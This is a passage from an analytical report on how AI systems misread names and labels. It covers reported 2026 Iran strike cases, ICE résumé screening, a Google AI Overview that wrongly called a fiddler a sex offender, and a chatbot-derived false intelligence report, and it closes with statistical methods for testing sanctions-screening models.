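The intended target may also have been next to the park. Amnesty International (2026) investigated strikes on police stations in two other Tehran neighbourhoods, Niloufar and Javadieh. The strikes killed at least 25 civilians and caused widespread damage to homes and other civilian structures, and neither the United States nor Israel confirmed carrying them out. Amnesty International had satellite images, videos and testimony, but could conclude only that the stations were "likely" the intended targets. Much less evidence is available about the park.

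The name may instead have misled a person. An analyst hurrying through a translated list could have read "Police Park" as a police compound. A keyword search could also have flagged it without any AI, just as the Pentagon's search for "gay" flagged the Enola Gay. A capable language model might be less likely to make this mistake, since the name includes the word "park". Still, the mistake is possible, since in the content moderation experiments Llama 2 often reacted to an alarming word even in a harmless context.

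Finally, the name could be a coincidence, which is more plausible than it seems. In an invented example, a city has 2,000 parks and bombs hit 20 of them for reasons unrelated to their names. The chance that one particular park is among the 20 is 1%. But people would write about any bombed park whose name suggests a police or military site, and if ten parks have such names, the chance that bombs hit at least one of them is about 10%.

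Parsi's explanation is therefore unproven. It is probably reasonable to suspect that the name played a part, because Police Park was hit while the attackers were looking for police. But the mistake could equally have come from a person, a keyword search or a language model, and pictures of tents or vehicles in the park before the strike would remove most of the suspicion about the name.

### The Minab school

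On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

Nothing suggests that a name caused the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, though the case is often cited alongside Police Park as an example of AI choosing a civilian site. The school's name is a Quranic phrase meaning "good tree". The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian naval base, and most reporting traces the strike to a record that still listed the site as military.

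The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, that the two had separate entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

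That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In the Iran campaign, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that speed, even a small share of outdated entries would matter. If one entry in a hundred were out of date, those targets would include about ten sites whose use might have changed.

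Accounts differ on what the entry said. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg report that US databases still listed the location as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been identified as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether US forces had hit the school by mistake or had taken it for the depot. If they were aiming at the depot and hit the school, the error would be in the location. An outdated classification remains the best-supported explanation, but the Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

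### What AI did at Minab

Maven was certainly part of the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says commanders could use it with Anthropic's Claude to list targets by type and rank them by importance. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* adds that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets.

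AI is much less likely to have produced the wrong description. The database entry was years old, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a similar view, based on its own sources.

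AI may still have repeated the old error. Klare cites a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. These accounts are compatible because a program that ranks military sites by importance takes each entry's description as given. It could rank a naval facility correctly based on its description even if the facility no longer existed.

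Later reporting blames how people relied on the software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, brought Bloomberg's account of the unreleased inquiry to a wider audience. Its headline overstates the findings, which list overreliance on AI along with outdated intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody in that role reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

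Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that the staff had been counting on a check that the program was not built to make, though it does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

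The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, but the two could be describing different programs or different warnings, since software can detect that a record is old much more easily than it can detect that a playground contradicts the record.

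According to Semafor, people who looked at the entry had little reason to suspect that it was outdated unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A second reviewer, human or machine, would have had the same problem if they read only that entry, much like a second language model reading the same two names.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists the strike as involving a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system, and the public evidence supports little more than that.

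At Minab, the school's name might have helped if anyone had looked it up, but the building's current name and use never reached the people choosing targets. Some targeting experts have proposed that software automatically compare military entries with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. At Police Park, by contrast, a name may have counted for more than what was on the ground.

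### Map labels in the Shiraz strike

On the evening of 5 March 2026, an airstrike destroyed an ambulance station and neighbouring buildings in Zibashahr, on the edge of the southern city of Shiraz. Local officials reported 20 dead and 30 injured. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack, but US Central Command confirmed a strike on the city's airport the same day.

The site was well labelled. Misbar (2026), an Arabic fact-checking organisation, found the emergency building on Google Maps, just inside the gate of a temporary accommodation camp. New Lines Magazine's *An Airstrike Hit an Iranian Emergency Medical Base in Shiraz, Killing 20* found images on the Iranian navigation app Neshan of a sign reading "Zibashahr Emergency Shelter (Traveler's Camp)". OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map, had shown a military site less than 200 metres away, across a highway, for at least seven years.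 Satellite images showed armoured vehicles at the military site and no damage to it after the strike.

These facts first suggested that someone had confused the camp with the base. Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting specialist, thought a miss highly improbable. The attacker had probably used at least three precision weapons, and Bryant had never seen one land 200 metres off, let alone three that each landed on a building. His argument is stronger against a miss than against a misidentification, because precision weapons hit the buildings that planners select, including any they have wrongly assigned to the base across the road.

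Three months later, Alavi (2026) offered a different explanation in *Inside the strike on a Shiraz lodging complex*, written for Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of Iran's government. According to Alavi, members of the Revolutionary Guards and allied forces had moved into the camp during the war and were probably the target. A news agency linked to the Basij had itself reported that missiles hit dormitory and administrative buildings and that military personnel were among the casualties. Of the 16 victims named at an official memorial, seven belonged to the Guards or the Basij and nine were civilians.

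If Alavi is right, the map labels had little influence on the choice of target. They correctly described the camp's ordinary use but could not show who had arrived that week. The word "camp" can mean a campsite or a barracks, so the name could conceivably have been misread, but none of these investigations found evidence that it was. The presence of the Guards explains the strike better.

The labels did show an ambulance station beside the camp, so anyone who checked a public map would have known it was there. Even if the soldiers made part of the camp a legitimate target, the station kept its legal protection unless someone was using it for hostile acts, and Alavi found no sign of that.

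Labels for the nearby base are less consistent. Misbar attributes it to the Guards' naval forces, while Alavi describes a ground-forces complex that also has links to an aerospace unit. A program that merged such sources would have to reconcile the labels or keep all of them, and a volunteer's map entry is little help in choosing between them.

The Shiraz case is also a reason for caution about Police Park. In the first days, a camp full of civilians beside an untouched military base looked like a clear case of mistaken identity. Images from the site, local reports and the names of the dead later showed that soldiers had probably been inside the camp.

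### Changing the name and nothing else

None of these cases shows how often a misleading name changes a model's judgment of a place. In each one the name, the location and the use of the site come together, so nobody can tell which of them the system relied on. An experiment can separate them by showing a model the same coordinates and the same satellite image under different names:

| What is really there | Name given to the model | What the answers measure |
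|---|---|---|
| A park | Pomegranate Garden | False flags without a misleading name |
| The same park | Police Park | Extra false flags that the name causes |
| A police station | Police Station | Detection when the name helps |
| The same station | Pomegranate House | Detection when it does not |

The last two rows are needed to detect a model that labels every site a park regardless of its name, since it would score perfectly on the first half of the test. Testing every site with the name alone, the image alone and both together would show whether the image corrects a misleading name or the name overrides the image.

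The model should have a "cannot tell" option. A police station may look like any other office block from above, and relying on its name is sensible when the image gives no clue. Labeling a picture of lawns and footpaths "police" is a worse mistake. The researchers should therefore have people judge the images without names first, and report results for the clear and unclear images separately.

Police Park would now make a poor test item because it has been in the news since March 2026, and a recent model may know the answer from its training text. Less famous parks with invented names would avoid this problem. Coordinates can also reveal the answer if the model recognises them, though a model that contradicts the supplied name because it knows the location would at least be using relevant knowledge.

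Each name should be tested in Persian script, Latin letters and English translation, because a model's errors on place names could change with the script, as they did on personal names. Testing *kalantari* against *pelis* would also show whether translation makes the model more likely to mistake a park for a police station.

Suppose such a test found that a model wrongly flagged 1% of parks with neutral names and 40% of the same parks when given misleading ones (again, invented numbers). In a city with 2,000 parks, ten of them with misleading names, the model would wrongly flag about four of those ten and about 20 of the other 1,990. A misleading name would make a park 40 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but about five out of six wrongly flagged parks would have neutral names.

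## Reported cases in which an AI misreading led to action

Nobody has shown that an AI system misread the name of Police Park, or that AI wrote the outdated record behind the Minab strike. The evidence is better for the four cases below, in which people saw the wrong output or learned something about how the software produced it. One of these errors nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, but it is not public whether a word or a name caused it.

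### "Officer" on a résumé

In 2025 ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. It used an AI tool to find applicants who had worked in law enforcement, because they needed only four weeks of online training. Everyone else had to spend eight weeks at an academy in Georgia, learning immigration law and how to handle a gun.

According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the AI tool ICE used to screen résumés flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer". These applicants included compliance officers, who check that a company follows the rules, and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The tool put most new applicants in the experienced group, and ICE sent many recruits with no police background to field offices without the academy course. ICE noticed the mistake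 in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive, and began checking new hires' résumés by hand.

NBC News relied on two unnamed law enforcement officials. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed what it called a "technological snag". Its spokesperson said the error had affected about 200 hires, who then went to the academy for full training, and that nobody had taken up enforcement duties without appropriate training. The two officials thought the recruits had probably also received training from their field offices before being sent out. Nobody has reported harm to the public from the error.

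It is unclear whether the tool was a language model. The AI Incident Database's *ICE AI Resume Screening Error Allegedly Routed Inexperienced Recruits* (2026) lists both the tool and its developer as unknown. It cites two press articles, but the second relies on an earlier report, so it adds little confirmation. Finding the word "officer" requires no AI, and a current language model would be unlikely to mistake a compliance officer for a police officer unless instructed to look for the word.

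In most of the earlier cases, a mistaken flag stopped or delayed someone, who then had a reason to complain. In this case, it excused recruits from a longer course. They might not have known about the error, and they had little incentive to report it.

### A fiddler and another man called MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, was due to play on 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading in an AI Overview that he was a sex offender. AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and often places above its search results. According to MacIsaac's court claim, reported in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), community members had seen the summary and complained.

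A Google AI summary falsely said that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. The Globe and Mail found only one public record of legal trouble, a discharge for cannabis possession more than 20 years earlier (*Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, 2025). Google's software had mixed his biography with that of another man, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador.

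*AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (The Globe and Mail, National Post and The Canadian Press, 2025) reports that the two men share a surname but not a full name. A bank following OFAC's earlier guidance could have closed an alert that rested only on a matching surname. Google has not explained how the mix-up happened, beyond saying that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The surname probably contributed, since the software would have had little reason to connect the musician with a man who had a different one, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Both men also come from Atlantic Canada, which may have made the connection seem stronger.

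The adverse-media experiment described earlier did not measure this hard case, in which the alarming search results are about someone else. A bank's analyst might have asked for a date of birth, but the First Nation had only a finished summary, which read as though someone had already confirmed that the convictions were his.

MacIsaac learned of the error because the First Nation told him why it had cancelled. The First Nation later apologised and said he would be welcome to perform there. He told The Globe and Mail he worried that other promoters might have decided not to book him without telling him why.

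Correcting the summary took more than one change. A search for MacIsaac's name alone stopped producing an AI biography, but The Globe and Mail found that adding a town connected with the other man brought the conviction back, until that summary disappeared too. By May 2026, according to National Post, searches for MacIsaac brought up summaries about the removed errors. A search for the other man's offences returned an accurate warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician, so the two men's names still appeared together.

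In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. The claim, as quoted in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, states that Google never apologised, although The Canadian Press had reported in December that MacIsaac said Google had apologised. No court decided whether Google had apologised, or any other issue in the case. MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on 29 July with a notice that gave no reason, as Ridder reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

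The case might have settled whether Google is the publisher of its AI summaries under Canadian law. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada held that merely linking to a defamatory statement does not count as publishing it. A media lawyer not involved in the case told National Post that Google would struggle to use that defence for a summary it had written itself. In a similar case, a Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, a ruling Google disputes (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). In July 2026 Google also failed to get an American activist's lawsuit over false AI statements dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

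### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to prepare it.

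The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the steps that CNN described:

1. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.
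3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report.
4. Commanders received the report and began preparing to intercept the ship.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report's origins only shortly before the operation. They learned that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) repeats CNN's sourcing for these details. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said that a boarding party was preparing, and one of those two and another source said that planes were in the air. One person said the report "almost started a war".

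It is unknown whether a word or a name caused the error. The chatbot could have misread a term on the manifest. Centrifuges, for example, can enrich uranium, but dairies use them to separate cream. It could also have confused the ship or a company with another of the same name, misinterpreted an intercepted message, or made up the conclusion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, which would mean the chatbot made up the conclusion, but cites no source for the mechanism beyond CNN's account. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Without the manifest and the chatbot's full answer, nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is correct.

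The other articles all rely on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm the story. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to Agence France-Presse, whose article The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four sources with knowledge of the episode reasonably support the main events, but none of the documents is public.

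The chatbot's conclusion should have raised doubts, whatever its cause. So few ships carry nuclear weapons parts that most such alarms would be false even if the chatbot seldom made mistakes, as with watchlist alerts. An alarm is more likely to be correct if an analyst asks only about ships already under suspicion, but the analyst would still need strong evidence.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

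In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had made false accusations about both men in 2023, so OpenAI may have blocked their names to stop it from doing so again.

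ChatGPT's failure to write certain names seems to have come from a hard-coded block, a fixed rule that stops any output containing a certain string, rather than from the model itself. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website could get those names in an answer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again.

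OpenAI did not explain how the name had got into the tool. Some users guessed that David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist, had asked for its removal, which he denied. Others mentioned a theatre historian called David Mayer, who had ended up on a US security list because a Chechen militant had used the name as an alias. No evidence connects that list to OpenAI's block.

A block of this kind affects everyone with the name because it applies regardless of the rest of the sentence. While "David Mayer" was blocked, ChatGPT could not finish a letter to anyone with that name or sort a class list that included it. A block on "Jonathan Turley" prevents false statements about the professor, but also true ones about him and anyone else with his name. TransUnion's remedy for Sandra Cortez had a similar flaw, since it suppressed sanctions alerts for everyone with her name.

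In alert review, such a block could cause false flags on the same name indefinitely. Huyut's software, for example, escalates an alert whenever it cannot read the model's reply. If a block cut off every reply containing a customer's name, the software would escalate every alert about that customer, even when the date of birth clearly ruled out a match.

### Where someone could have caught each error

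| Case | What would have exposed the error | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE recruits | The full job title and the employer | ICE | After recruits had reached field offices |
| MacIsaac | The first name and details in the original articles | MacIsaac, once the organisers gave their reason | After the cancellation |
| Chinese ship | The manifest and the other intelligence | Military officials | Shortly before the boarding |
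| "David Mayer" | Asking ChatGPT to write the name | Users | After OpenAI had put the block into use |

ICE was in the best position to prevent its error. It had the résumés and knew what counted as police experience, so a trial on a few dozen applications, including some from compliance officers, would probably have shown the error before any recruits started training. OpenAI could also have tested each name on its block list, but that would only have shown that the block worked, and finding the harm required checking how many other people had the name.

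The First Nation could not test Google's software, but someone there could have looked for the news articles about the convictions. Checking the summary alone would not have revealed the error, because it contained no sign that it described two people. The intelligence report on the ship also contained no sign of its mistake. Commanders treated it as accurate because it looked like any other report, and officials found the mistake only when they checked its source material.

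The ship is also the only case in which a check came before the action it was meant to prevent, but it came after the report had circulated. If the analyst had compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest first, the report might never have circulated. CNN's sources said the military has no common standard for verifying information that AI produces.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

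No error rate can be calculated for any of these cases because the denominator is missing. The Department of Homeland Security's figure of about 200 comes closest to allowing one. Dividing it by ICE's target of 10,000 hires gives 2%, but that is a share of all planned hires, including people who really had police experience and people hired after ICE found the mistake. Calculating the tool's precision would require knowing how many people it flagged as experienced and how many of them really were.

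The figure also leaves out experienced recruits the tool missed. A former detective or deputy sheriff whose résumé never used the word "officer" might have taken the eight-week course unnecessarily, and neither the recruit nor ICE would have had much reason to suspect the software.

Silent errors are a larger problem for the other cases. An error like MacIsaac's reaches the news only if someone acts on it and tells the person affected why, and that person or someone else then goes to a reporter. Suppose that AI summaries wrongly link 1,000 performers with crimes in a year, 20 of them lose a booking, the organisers tell 5 of them the reason, and 1 contacts a newspaper. There would then be one article for 1,000 errors. A year with only 50 errors could also result in one article if organisers were more open about their reasons.

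The ship case became public because four people talked to CNN. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before, but nobody has published how many, or whether anyone caught them in time.

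## How to measure name errors before a system is used

A small trial can expose an obvious fault such as ICE's "officer" error. But to measure an error rate, the tester needs a larger set of cases, all with known correct answers, that includes enough of each difficult kind of name. The main example here is a bank that reviews sanctions alerts, but platforms and agencies can follow the same steps with their own lists and policies.

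### Building the test set

The tester should write down the policy first, because the right answer can depend on it, as it does for Sean Byrne. Each group of cases, or stratum, then covers one kind of difficulty:

| Stratum | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact namesake, birth date conflicts | Sergio Ramirez, born 25 years after the listed man | Close |
| Exact namesake, nothing else to compare | Sean Byrne | Escalate |
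| Near-name | Mellot for the listed Mellat | Close |
| Misleading word in a name | A boat club named after the Isis, part of the Thames | Close |
| True match, exact name or alias | A listed person under the listed spelling | Escalate |
| True match, transliterated | Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman | Escalate |
| True match, other variation | Changed word order, a missing part, a typing error, an added title | Escalate |

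These cases should go through the whole system, because testing only the language model won't show which listed people the matcher failed to flag. The near-names should also be close enough to raise an alert, like the non-matches in the OpenSanctions data. Smith and colleagues found that those non-matches had 3.7 fields in common on average, compared with 4.7 for true matches.

Testers can use problems found in real records to choose which variations to include. When the FCA tested British firms' screening systems, it found that titles and suffixes sometimes pushed a name's score below the alert threshold. It also found customer records with a placeholder instead of a real date of birth. A test set would miss both problems if every customer in it had a real date of birth and a name without a title or suffix.

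### Counting people as well as alerts

The results should give the pass-through rate and the miss rate, both per alert and per person. A customer whose name resembles several entries raises several alerts, and one open alert is enough to hold up the account. If a model wrongly keeps open 5% of false alerts, and its errors are independent, an innocent customer with one alert has a 5% chance of escalation, and one with five alerts has a 23% chance. Customers with alerts in Huyut's experiment had about two alerts each.

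For listed people, counting by person can overstate a model's performance. A model may wrongly close the alert on the person's own entry but escalate an alert on someone else's. Huyut's method counts this as a success because the person still reaches level 2, although the level-2 investigator may be looking at the wrong entry. Also counting wrongly closed alerts on the correct entry would reveal the error.

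Both rates also need to be broken down by the origin and script of the name, because an overall pass-through rate of 2% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of customers and 11% for the other tenth.

### The name-swap test

A gap between groups may have a cause other than the names, such as less complete records for customers with Arabic names. A name-swap test separates the two explanations by changing only the name in each record and counting how many decisions change.

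Economists used this design before language models existed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces its popularity to a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which employers' response rates to fictitious résumés differed substantially depending on the name. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the design to words for groups of people. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They proposed that swapping such words should change the score by no more than a chosen tolerance, but only if the swap leaves the right answer unchanged.

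That condition matters in screening because a name is legitimate evidence, so replacing a listed person's name with an unrelated one should change the decision. Two kinds of swap avoid this problem. When the date of birth already rules out a match, the tester can give the customer an unrelated name, and the right decision is still to close the alert. The tester can also change the name on both the customer's record and the list entry, keeping the two names as similar as they were.

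In an invented example, a bank runs 1,000 record pairs through a model. In 600 of them, an innocent customer has a birth date that conflicts with the listed person's, and in the other 400 the customer is the listed person. With English names, the model wrongly escalates 18 of the 600 and misses 4 of the 400. The bank then gives the 600 innocent customers unrelated names. The model still escalates 3 of the 18 and nobody new, so the names caused the other 15 false flags.

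Next, the bank replaces the English names with Arabic ones on both sides of all 1,000 pairs:

| | Wrong with English names | Wrong with Arabic names | Wrong only with English | Wrong only with Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 innocent customers, escalated | 18 | 48 | 4 | 34 |
| 400 listed people, missed | 4 | 14 | 1 | 11 |

The swap changed 50 decisions, or 5%, but the direction of the changes is more informative than the total. The pass-through rate rose from 3% to 8%, and the miss rate from 1% to 3.5%. Both errors increased, so the model is worse at telling these names apart, and changing the threshold would not fix that. If it had only become more likely to escalate Arabic names, it would have missed fewer listed people. If the swap had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4 would occur less than once in a million tests, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 about six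 times in a thousand.

A test for name errors needs a control because some decisions change for no good reason. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 language models pairs of scenarios about decisions such as loans and sentencing. Changing names and other demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average. In a control set of 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, about 5% of decisions changed, so these changes had no larger effect than harmless edits. The 5% figure doesn't apply to every model, since three of them changed fewer than 1.5% of their decisions across all the swaps. A bank should therefore measure the noise in its own system by running the same pairs twice and by making harmless edits.

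Basu and Chakraborty also compared each swap with 20 random word substitutions. They counted a "win" when the swap changed the decision and at least some of the random edits did not, and took a win rate above 55% as evidence of a real effect. Because a win requires a changed decision, a model that changes 6% of its decisions after swaps can never have a win rate above 6%, so almost no model could reach their cutoff. Directly comparing how often swaps and random edits change decisions avoids this problem.

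A name can suggest age and social class as well as origin, so the test should use many names from each group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) includes invented words such as "Zephyrox" among its controls, but warns that these also remove any recognisable name from the text. Results from these controls might therefore reflect how a model handles nonsense words.

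### The version for places

For places, the tester keeps the coordinates and satellite image fixed and changes the name, as in the Police Park design described earlier. Suppose the test covers 500 parks and 500 police stations, each under two names (again, invented numbers):

| | Neutral name | "Police" in the name |
|---|---|---|
| Parks that the model labels as police sites | 5 (1%) | 60 (12%) |
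| Police stations that the model recognises | 380 (76%) | 480 (96%) |

The word "police" adds 55 false flags among the parks, but it also helps the model recognise 100 more stations. Removing names from the model's input would therefore prevent those false flags and cause it to miss more stations.

Two other place errors need different edits. For places that share a name, such as the two Tripolis, the tester should keep the name and change the details that indicate the country. For outdated labels, the tester can keep the old label and replace an old image with a recent one. If a former barracks is now a school and the model still calls it a barracks, the model is relying on the label.

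### How many cases are enough

A system can miss no one in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If each listed person has a chance p of being missed, the chance of seeing no misses among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

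Fuzzy matching found all 200 people with exact names in Huyut's experiment. By this rule, that shows a miss rate below 1.5%, which at a large bank could still be several people. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 true matches, and more if the test finds any misses:

| Misses found | True matches needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
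| 3 | about 7,800 |

A test of 3,000 that allows no misses would also fail many good systems. A model with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. In a test of 7,800 that allows up to three misses, it would pass 45% of the time.

The bound applies separately to each stratum. If 300 of the 3,000 cases are transliterations, a perfect result shows a miss rate below 1% for them. False alerts are easier to collect, and the pass-through rate rarely has to be so low. If a model keeps open 50 of 1,000 false alerts, its true pass-through rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%.

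The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but tests that reuse the same name are not. *Token-Level Diagnostics* combines 120 pairs of names with 14 text templates and other variations to make 55,440 tests. A model that makes errors on a name in one template will probably make them in many others, so the evidence about names is closer to 120 independent cases than to 55,440.

The tester should also fix the sample size and the pass mark before seeing results. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to stop while the results look good or to relax the mark. Huyut sealed the registered hypotheses and tests with a cryptographic hash, a code that would reveal later changes.

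### Why production logs leave out the misses

A bank cannot reliably calculate the rates from alerts it has already handled, because staff investigate only the escalated alerts. If a model wrongly closes an alert on a listed person, the log records it as a false alert that was correctly closed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing if the judge releases them.

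The same gap arises when a bank tests a new model on old alerts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the lender could check whether the loan was repaid, but when the system would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. In screening, when the model would escalate an alert that analysts had closed, it is unclear whether the analysts missed a listed person or the model is raising a false alarm.

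Checking a random sample of closed alerts lets the bank estimate how many true alerts its model wrongly closed. The invented bank has 99 true alerts and 19,998 false ones. Suppose its model wrongly closes 30 of the true alerts and correctly closes 18,998 of the false ones. Analysts investigate the remaining 1,069 and find 69 listed customers.

The bank now draws 5,000 of the 19,028 closed alerts at random, and analysts review them without seeing the model's decision or reasons. They would find about 8 true matches. Each sampled alert represents 3.8 closed ones, so the estimated total is 30 misses. The estimated miss rate is 30 ÷ (69 + 30), or about 30%, compared with zero from the log alone. Because the sample contains only 8 matches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 47%.

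Finding no misses in a small sample does not rule out many misses overall. If analysts checked 1,000 closed alerts and found no misses, the upper bound under the rule of three would be 0.3% of closed alerts, or 57 people, almost as many as the 69 the bank had found.

The bank can make better use of its analysts by checking a larger share of the risky alerts. Suppose 2,000 of the closed alerts have a missing date or a small date discrepancy, and 24 of the 30 misses are among them. The bank could check all 2,000, plus 1,000 of the other 17,028, which would take 3,000 reviews instead of 5,000. This would find those 24 misses and give some information about the rest. Each miss found among the 1,000 would count as about 17 in the estimate.

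Every closed alert must have some chance of selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that partly observed outcomes can be used to measure an algorithm's performance if every kind of case has some chance of being observed and, among cases with the same recorded details, that chance does not depend on the true answer. Random sampling satisfies both conditions by design. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that statistical adjustment of an ordinary log often cannot replace it. If a model always closes a certain kind of alert, the log contains no investigated cases of that kind to adjust.

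Sampling closed alerts will not find listed people who never triggered an alert. The invented bank has one such person among about 980,000 customers, so the practical way to measure the matcher's misses is to plant test records with known answers.

### What can make the results wrong

Synthetic names may be easier to match than real ones, or difficult in different ways, because the program that generates them applies a few spelling rules and leaves out mistakes that clerks make but nobody thought to program. A bank can make the test more realistic by collecting errors that staff later corrected in its own files, such as misspelled surnames, and making the same mistakes in listed names. It can use real customers' names for the innocent customers in the test.

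Public sanctions lists are probably in many models' training data. A model trained on a listed name might find true matches for it more easily than for a newly listed person's name. It might also wrongly flag more people who share the name it was trained on. Smith and colleagues' data give the date each record entered the database, so a tester can compare results on entries added before and after a model's training period. A large difference would suggest that the model is relying on memorised names.

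Errors in the program that generates the test cases can reverse a study's conclusion, as wrongly constructed birth dates did in Huyut's study. A simple rule that applies the policy's date test exactly can expose such errors before any model runs. The rule should miss no listed person, so each miss points to a mistake in the test set or in the rule. In Huyut's pilot, the rule missed 2 of 112 listed customers, but Huyut did not investigate until after the full run. Comparing dates will not reveal that a supposedly different surname is really one of the listed person's aliases, so someone should also check a sample of the names by hand.

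Model updates can make a correct result out of date, and a provider may change a model without changing its product name. The bank should record the exact version, keep the test set and run it again after each update. It should then compare the number of changed decisions with the noise it measured earlier. It should also keep some cases private and add new ones, so that staff do not tune the prompt to fit one familiar set. The FCA lists retesting after changes to the sanctions list or the matching logic as good practice.

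### What supervisors ask for

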